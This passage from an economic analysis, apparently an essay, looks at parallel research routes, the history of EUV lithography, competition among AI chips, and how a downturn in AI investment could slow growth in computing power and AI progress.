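A second prototype saves more than it costs, because it makes the Air Force less likely to be left with an expensive design. When time is also given a monetary value, building three prototypes is best.

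Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With a limit of three prototypes, this costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. It needs $10 million in the first 20 months, compared with $30 million for three prototypes at once. A company short of cash in a recession might well choose it. Its product would arrive 19 months later on average, even though the company had not given up on any design in advance.

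Scherer also finds that parallel research is worth more when the eventual benefits are larger. A company that expects weak sales for years therefore has a reason to pursue fewer routes even if it can afford them all.

#### When one shock hits every route

If n independent routes each have a probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five routes, each with a 30% chance of succeeding, give an 83% chance of at least one success. Cutting them to two lowers this to 51%. If all five continue but there is a 20% chance of a funding crisis that ends them all, the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 83%, or 67%. The risk of complete failure almost doubles, from 17% to 33%.

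Adding more routes hardly helps against such a crisis. Ten routes would have a 97% chance of success without it but only 78% with it, and no number of routes could raise the chance above 80%. Reducing the remaining risk requires funding the routes from separate sources.

Scherer describes five methods of producing the material for the atomic bomb. In May 1942, officials expected each to cost about $100 million. Four reached production. The fifth, the centrifuge, failed despite being among the favourites in December 1941, so it was wise to try several. But the US government paid for all five, and having several methods would not have kept the project going if the government had withdrawn.

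### The search for a successor to optical lithography

Lithography is a good test of these ideas because chipmakers spent decades developing rival ways to print circuits. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, and in 1975 Moore expected electron beams and X-rays to provide them.

#### A limit that kept moving

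Experts had been wrongly predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977, as Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found. They based the predictions on a formula from optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens and the chemicals. The experts assumed a k of 1, a numerical aperture of 0.167 and a wavelength no shorter than about 240 nanometres, which gives a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

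The formula was right, but two of the assumptions were too pessimistic. Manufacturers learned to make lenses with a numerical aperture of about 0.43, and better chemicals and more skilled users lowered k to 0.8 in production. At the same wavelength, these values give a limit of 0.45 micrometres. The experts had ruled out larger lenses because they leave less room for error in focusing on the silicon, but chipmakers became precise enough to use them. By 1994 the expected limit was about 0.2 micrometres.

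Henderson concludes that S-curves describe a technology's past well but predict its limits poorly. She also cites Clayton Christensen's research on disk drives, which found that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. A company that believes an old technology is finished moves its money to a new one, and the old technology then stops improving. In such cases, the switch to the new technology partly causes the levelling-off that is supposed to explain it.

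#### Five candidates

NIST, the US government's standards and technology institute, listed five possible replacements: X-rays, ion beams, extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and two electron-beam methods. One of the electron-beam methods, SCALPEL, came from Bell Labs.

X-ray lithography had a long head start. The United States had spent about $1 billion on it over 15 years, according to Solid State Technology's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), and Henderson puts IBM's spending alone at more than that. But the mask, the template for the circuit, needed a pattern as small as the circuit itself and had to sit within a few thousandths of a millimetre of the silicon. Electron beams could draw very fine lines, but too slowly for mass production.

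EUV looked less promising at first. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) traces it to American experiments with X-ray microscopes and telescopes in 1981. When the Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented early results in 1986, the audience doubted that he had made an image. The same year, reviewers for the US government rejected a Bell Labs proposal, insisting that nobody would ever need to print features as small as 0.1 micrometres on silicon chips. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so EUV machines need a vacuum and almost perfect mirrors. Today's machines produce the light by firing lasers at 50,000 drops of tin a second.

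In 1997 a task force of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, ranked EUV fourth, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. If chipmakers had then paid for only the top two, they would have dropped the technology that eventually succeeded. Opinion changed quickly, and SEMATECH's next workshop narrowed the field to two technologies for continued funding in 1999, including SCALPEL, according to *Favored SCALPEL's continued progress* (1999). EUV was the other technology chosen.

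The five candidates also shared many of their backers, so their budgets were not independent. ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, was working on EUV, SCALPEL and ion beams at the same time (Photonics Online, 1999). Motorola supported EUV and X-rays, and an Applied Materials announcement (1999) lists it among SCALPEL's backers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped to pay for SCALPEL (*Lucent steps and scans with electron-beam lithography*, Laser Focus World, 1997) and belonged to an X-ray consortium (*X-ray masks report progress at SPIE*, Solid State Technology).

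#### Who kept paying?

EUV came closest to losing its American funding during an economic boom. The Department of Energy cut its budget in the 1990s and stopped paying for the national EUV programme, and Congress declined to support it. A group of companies led by Intel then agreed to pay the national laboratories $250 million over three years. That was about $83 million a year, or 2% of what Intel alone spent on research in 2000. Solid State Technology judged that without this money, EUV would have disappeared as an option.

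Intel's money mattered again in the slump of 2001, when worldwide chip sales fell 32% and many companies had less to spend on research. The group completed its first full-scale prototype that April, according to Intel's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001). VerWey reports that Intel continued to fund EUV when others could not afford to. Intel invested $20 million in Cymer, a struggling developer of EUV light sources, and bought $90 million of bonds from the Japanese company Nikon, partly to draw Nikon further into EUV.

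Several companies did abandon a route during these years. The table gives the main decisions and the reasons that VerWey reports.

| Date | Decision | Reason | US economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2000 | Canon announces the end of its X-ray work | Could use the research for EUV | Expansion |
| 2000–01 | ASML and Applied Materials give up SCALPEL | Slower than EUV, and useful for fewer generations of chips | End of an expansion |
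| 2005 | Nikon gives up electron beams | Too slow | Expansion |
| By 2009 | Canon leaves EUV | Continuing technical problems | Great Recession |
| 2011 | Nikon leaves EUV | Rising development costs | Expansion |

The timing does not suggest that recessions determined which route succeeded. ASML and Applied Materials had dropped SCALPEL by November 2000, according to Solid State Technology, months before the US recession began. Still, US recession dates are an imperfect guide to the budgets of Japanese and Dutch companies, and chip sales recovered only slowly between 2002 and 2005. Tight budgets may have made companies less patient with a route that was already in trouble.

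#### Fourteen years late

The industry's roadmap called for a new kind of lithography by 2005, but Samsung and TSMC did not ship the first products made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light until 2019. None of the five candidates was ready on time. Chips kept improving because engineers found ways to keep using deep ultraviolet light, though this took more work. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV.

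The old technology was therefore the most valuable backup for those 14 years. Its success also made EUV less urgent, so the two routes were not fully independent even technically.

Money became a problem again just before EUV succeeded. By 2012 ASML, the only company still developing the machines, was short of cash. Intel agreed to put $4 billion into ASML shares and further EUV development, and Samsung and TSMC agreed to put in $1 billion each. All three were customers that needed the machine, so a slump deep enough to threaten all of them would also have threatened the last remaining route.

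Rising costs have made it much harder to support rival technical routes. In 2001 ASML and Nikon expected to charge $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine, but the first early version cost $120 million in 2010. Prototypes are no longer cheap, so one of Nelson's conditions for funding several at once no longer holds.

New attempts are small by comparison. Substrate, a start-up that wants to revive X-ray lithography, has raised $100 million. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, notes that Substrate's $1 billion valuation was about one two-thousandth of the combined value of ASML and TSMC. The US government has awarded xLight $150 million for a prototype of a more powerful light source, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). If the light source works, it would improve EUV machines rather than compete with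 them.

### Competing AI chips

AI developers can now use chips from several designers. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025, with performance per dollar relative to NVIDIA's H100.

| Chip | Designer | Performance per dollar | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | NVIDIA | 1.0 | $0.6 billion |
| GB200 | NVIDIA | 1.8 | $15.5 billion |
| GB300 | NVIDIA | 2.3 | $32.0 billion |
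| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.4 | $1.3 billion |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.9 | $1.6 billion |

Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips near cost, while NVIDIA's prices include its profit, which makes Google's and Amazon's chips appear to be far better value. If NVIDIA's gross margin on a GB300 is 60%, the chip offers about as much performance per dollar of cost as Google's TPU v6e.

Two alternatives to NVIDIA's chips, Trainium2 and the TPU v6e, already accounted for about 11% of the performance bought in the quarter among the chips that Epoch AI tracks, for about 5% of the spending. If NVIDIA's next design disappointed, some buyers could switch to these chips, although they would have to adapt their software.

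Separate designs do not help if the problem lies with a shared supplier. All the most advanced AI chips depend on EUV machines, and VerWey notes that only ASML makes them. Few companies can manufacture advanced chips or memory, so rival designers may also be waiting for the same fabs and memory makers.

Suppose three designers each have a 10% chance of missing a generation for reasons of their own. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared fab or memory supplier delays everyone, the chance that all three miss it rises to 5.1%, about fifty times as high. Adding a fourth designer that uses the same suppliers would barely lower that risk.

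### The routes missing from the charts

Charts of computing show only the technologies that took over, so they make the replacement of one technology by another look more reliable than it is. Chipmakers spent many millions of dollars on electron beams and X-rays in the 1970s and 1980s, but neither displaced optical lithography. Pease (2005), in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, recalls that researchers had used an electron beam to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960, and 10 nanometres wide three years later. After those results, it would have been reasonable to expect electron beams to replace light within a decade or two.

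Even without this bias, the record is short, with only six handovers between Nordhaus's seven stages. If each handover had an 80% chance of happening in time to keep progress going, all six would do so 26% of the time, so six successes in a row would be quite compatible with a one-in-five risk of failure at the next. Counting all six as successes is also generous, because the cost of computing fell so little before the 1940s.

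To test fairly whether parallel routes keep progress going, researchers would need to list technologies as they began to stall, without knowing what came next, and count how often a replacement restored the old rate of improvement. Single-task speed on ordinary processors would count as a failure, because its growth slowed after 2005. A chart of total computing power per dollar does not show this slowdown, because it adds up the output of all the cores.

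## What would a downturn do to AI computing power now?

A few very large companies buy most AI chips, so a cut in their budgets would reduce sales for both NVIDIA and its rivals. The effect on AI computing power would depend on how much of its recent growth came from bigger budgets and how much from better chips.

### Spending and price-performance

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. This factor is the product of two others:

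growth in computing power sold = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of the chips companies bought in 2023–25 improved by a factor of 1.49 a year. Dividing the overall annual growth factor of 2.5 by 1.49 implies that inflation-adjusted spending grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for 56% of the overall growth.

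If budgets stopped growing but chips kept improving at the same rate, sales of computing power would rise by 49% a year instead of 150%. If buyers cut their budgets by 30%, sales of computing power would be roughly flat, because 0.7 × 1.49 is 1.04.

Installed computing power would still grow in a downturn. Suppose companies bought one unit of computing power this year and sales have always grown 2.5-fold each year. All the chips ever sold then total 1.67 units, and 60% of that is less than a year old. Buying another 1.04 units next year would raise the total by 63%, compared with 150% in a normal year. Scrapping old chips would make little difference, since chips more than four years old provide less than 3% of the total.

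The table shows the factor by which installed computing power would fall below its earlier trend if companies cut spending by 30% for a year.

| | Spending returns to its old path | Spending resumes its old growth from the lower level | Spending stays at the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the downturn year | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One year later | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Two years later | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

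A factor of 1.5 is about six months of growth at the old rate, and a factor of 4 is about 18 months. As with Wright's law, a slow recovery does more harm than the downturn.

The split between spending and price-performance is rough, because the two growth rates cover different periods. The factor of 2.5 describes sales since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, while the factor of 1.49 also covers 2023. Epoch AI's data suggest that spending played a larger part, since it roughly doubled in both 2024 and 2025. If so, price-performance needed to improve by a factor of only 1.25 a year for sales to grow by a factor of 2.5. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for the United States imply about the same figure. But the surge in price-performance after mid-2024 suggests the opposite. These estimates probably cover somewhat different sets of chips.

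If price-performance grew by only 25% a year, a 30% cut in spending would reduce sales of computing power by about 12%. Installed computing power would still rise by more than half.

### Investment in late 2026

The largest buyers plan to spend more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. These budgets also pay for buildings, power equipment and memory at shortage prices, so computing power will not grow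 in proportion to spending.

The four companies have much less cash to spare than they did a year ago. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell by 70% to $62 billion over the latest twelve months. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet, Google's parent, had a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, and its shares then had their worst trading day ever.

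Intel spent only 40% of its operating cash on factories and equipment in 2009. Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $34.9 billion, or 106% of its operating cash, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities, so it is not close to running out of money. But Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026) concludes that the AI boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it. S&P Global Ratings expects six of the largest AI investors to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

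Large cloud companies and data-centre developers had issued nearly $368 billion of bonds in 2026 by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives two broader counts of AI-related debt, an estimate of $599 billion and a Federal Reserve measure of over $680 billion.

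Some investors have become nervous. Khanna (2026) reports in *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* that an index of American-listed chip companies fell 14% in the month to 23 October, and the AI cloud provider CoreWeave lost more than 38%. *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the STAR50, an index of leading Chinese AI and chip companies, dropped 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in value. Traders blamed high share prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese data-centre equipment. Even after the fall, the index stood at about 100 times its companies' earnings, compared with 30 for America's Nasdaq 100.

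A fall in share prices makes it harder to raise money for new orders, though it does not by itself cancel existing ones. The Straits Times expects Chinese technology companies to sell fewer new shares.

Spending can also fall short for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, while its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) describes concerns that delays in construction, power and permits could defer hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Such delays could easily make a year's spending figures look like the start of a downturn.

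### Have companies built too much?

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, published *Financing the AI boom* in January 2026. The bulletin called the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate, but warned that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high expectations for their earnings.

A BIS working paper from July, *The AI investment race* (2026), is more worrying. It models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions. When one company invests more, part of its gain is business that a rival would have won. Each company ignores its rivals' losses, so together they invest more than the technology is worth to society.

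Using company accounts and published deals, the researchers estimate that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand for AI responds less to price. Returning to the efficient level from 1.5 times would cut investment by a third. If chip spending fell by a third, sales of computing power would stay flat at Epoch AI's rate of price-performance growth. Returning from three times the efficient level would mean a two-thirds cut, which would halve sales, although installed computing power would still grow by about 30% that year.

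The efficient level is the amount of spending that would be best for society, so neither figure is a forecast of what would happen in a crash. Companies might spend more than the efficient level for years, or cut to well below it in a panic.

In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts. Debt makes the busts worse, because AI hardware has few other uses and companies forced to sell it quickly get low prices. Many AI companies also own stakes in one another, so the failure of one can spread to others. The boom lasts only if AI turns out to be very productive.

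Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, instead use investment to infer how large a payoff investors expect. They find that the investment implies 5 to 58 percentage points of additional economic growth by 2030. If the upper figure is right, today's spending may prove reasonable. But in the BIS model, companies have a reason to spend heavily even when they expect a much smaller payoff, so investment may be a poor guide to its size.

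The largest AI investors are also making similar bets at the same time. The BIS warns that this exposes them all to the same disappointment, according to Fortune (2026). Rivalry kept chipmakers investing through past slumps and now drives AI spending too, but it would do little to sustain that spending if all the companies learned at once that AI was earning less than they had hoped.

A crash in AI investment could cause a recession, since this investment accounts for a substantial share of economic growth. The Great Recession began in housing and finance, and reached chipmakers through their customers. In a recession that began with AI, spending on computing hardware would probably fall much more than spending in the rest of the economy. Intel's and TSMC's steady investment in 2009 is therefore only limited reassurance.

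### From less computing power to slower AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect what AI can do. They measure ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model can complete with 50% reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

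Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used to train a model, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. E is the computing power researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much experiments speed up the search for better algorithms. A higher β means new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

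Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. When E grows steadily, the rate settles at the point where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Steady algorithmic progress therefore needs ever more computing power for experiments. If that computing power stopped growing, researchers would still find improvements, but their percentage gains would shrink each year.

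Whitfill and colleagues then assume that laboratories divide their research computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Because the time horizon and computing power both grew at steady rates in the past, the model gives a simple result:

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of research computing power

If growth in computing power halves, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven. If research computing power had been growing at 2.5 times a year and flat budgets slowed this to 1.49 times, the time horizon would eventually take about 16 months to double.

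The result holds only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of computing power multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and tests. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, though less so after adjusting for inefficient training. The researchers acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

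In OpenAI's own spending projections, computing power grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Based on those projections, the model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend suggests. The harder goal is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown begins.

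OpenAI's projection is milder than a crash in one respect, because spending grows more slowly rather than falling. But the slowdown is permanent, and in the model, lasting damage occurs only if computing power stays below its old path. After a short downturn, AI would catch up within about a year of computing power returning to that path, because the missed experiments would soon be few compared with the new ones.

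#### Longer waits for new capacity

Computing power may grow more slowly even without a downturn. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors are more likely to increase investment about tenfold at a time, and to see what each increase earns before paying for the next. It argued that they will not commit trillions of dollars at once because nobody knows what the returns will be.

Larger additions of computing power take longer to obtain. A laboratory can rent a few hundred or a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, and a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that the wait grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. At its earlier growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware by around 2030. Longer waits would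 delay that until around 2035.

Epoch AI also gives reasons why this estimate could be too pessimistic. xAI built a data centre with over 100,000 GPUs in 122 days. Better tests of AI's economic value could let investors decide whether to invest before a new model goes on sale, and a government could pay for a large project without waiting for returns. Spending figures do not yet clearly show a slowdown. The four largest American buyers increased their capital spending by 84% in the year after the forecast, though Microsoft's late deliveries show that waiting for capacity is a constraint.

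Long waits would also delay a downturn's effect on computing power. Data centres already under construction would keep adding computing power for a year or two after companies stopped approving new ones. But once demand recovered, replacing the cancelled projects would take just as long.

#### Would a stock-market crash be enough?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote a newsletter post about a possible crash in AI stocks. One reader replied that a crash could slow AI much more than the end of the dot-com boom slowed the internet. The reader argued that AI advances through exponential growth in computing power and better algorithms, which depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people entering the field, and that a crash would disrupt growth in both investment and people. The reader also feared that slower progress would discourage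 investment, which would slow progress further.

Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but argued that stocks could crash without investment falling much. The largest cloud companies have revenues that do not depend heavily on the economy. Past investment has also "baked in" much of the future growth in computing power, so a cut might not have visible effects for a couple of years, and further advances might have revived investment by then. This persuaded the reader that the feedback loop was less likely.

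Todd's first argument is now weaker, as Todd acknowledged, because companies borrow more and spend a larger share of their revenue. The second argument is probably stronger. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, covering hardware, data-centre capacity and energy over several years, which is more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. These contracts would make a sudden stop in spending less likely, although companies in serious trouble might renegotiate them.

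### What could offset a downturn?

A crash would make computing cheaper. Suppose a chipmaker's gross margin fell from 60% to 40% while its production costs stayed the same. Its prices would fall by a third, and a dollar would buy 1.5 times as much computing power. That would make up for a 30% cut in spending, even if the chips did not improve. Memory prices could fall even further, because memory makers' margins are very high after the shortage.

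Bankrupt data-centre owners might also sell used chips at very low prices. University researchers and small companies could then afford far more computing power. But reselling a chip adds nothing to installed computing power unless the chip was previously idle, and a large supply of used chips would reduce sales of new ones. If chipmakers' margins stayed low, they might have to cut research.

Governments could replace some of the lost demand. Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to speed up construction, and government orders during the Second World War helped speed up progress in computing. If the four largest American buyers cut their spending by 30%, replacing it would cost about $220 billion a year at 2026 levels. Official support also has limits, since China's AI stocks crashed even though its government had encouraged investment in AI.

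#### Better algorithms

Better algorithms could do more than either of these. Epoch AI defines software progress as the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a laboratory can train a model as capable as the previous year's with a third of the computing power.

Estimates of this rate vary widely. Research by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023 puts it at about threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, but this measures the yearly reduction in computing power needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. Reaching a new capability for the first time may be much harder.

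Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that outside estimates have usually been too high. This casts some doubt on forecasts that rely on those estimates, including Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training computing power.

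The effect of a downturn depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. If training computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, their product grows 7.5-fold. If flat budgets cut growth in computing power to 1.49-fold but efficiency still tripled, the product would grow about 4.5-fold, which is 26% slower on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the slowdown would be only 19%. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms slow down along with computing power, and progress would eventually be 56% slower.

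Kaplan's article does not settle this, because it also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers usually need to train models to find out whether an idea works, and some ideas are useful only at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a greater advantage over the older LSTM design in larger models. A measured gain in efficiency can therefore come partly from using more computing power.

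Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, probably overstate the harm from a slowdown in computing power. Their main model leaves out researchers, so hiring more people, or using AI to do their work, cannot speed up algorithmic progress. In a version that includes human researchers, the slowdown does less harm if the number of researchers keeps growing. But in a real downturn, laboratories would probably hire fewer people as well, and the original result would hold.

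AI systems may replace some of this labour. AP (2026) reports, citing an assessment by the research organisation METR, that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the speedup comes from AI doing the research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI systems that do research need chips, so a laboratory that relies on these systems may become more dependent on computing power.

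A laboratory could protect its research for a while by moving chips to it from other uses. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that laboratories could keep increasing training computing power fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of the total. More efficient models could also free up chips that now serve customers. Meta expects the cost of running its Muse models to fall to less than a tenth of its current level within a year. But a laboratory short of money has a strong reason to keep its chips working for paying customers, because experiments bring in no immediate revenue.
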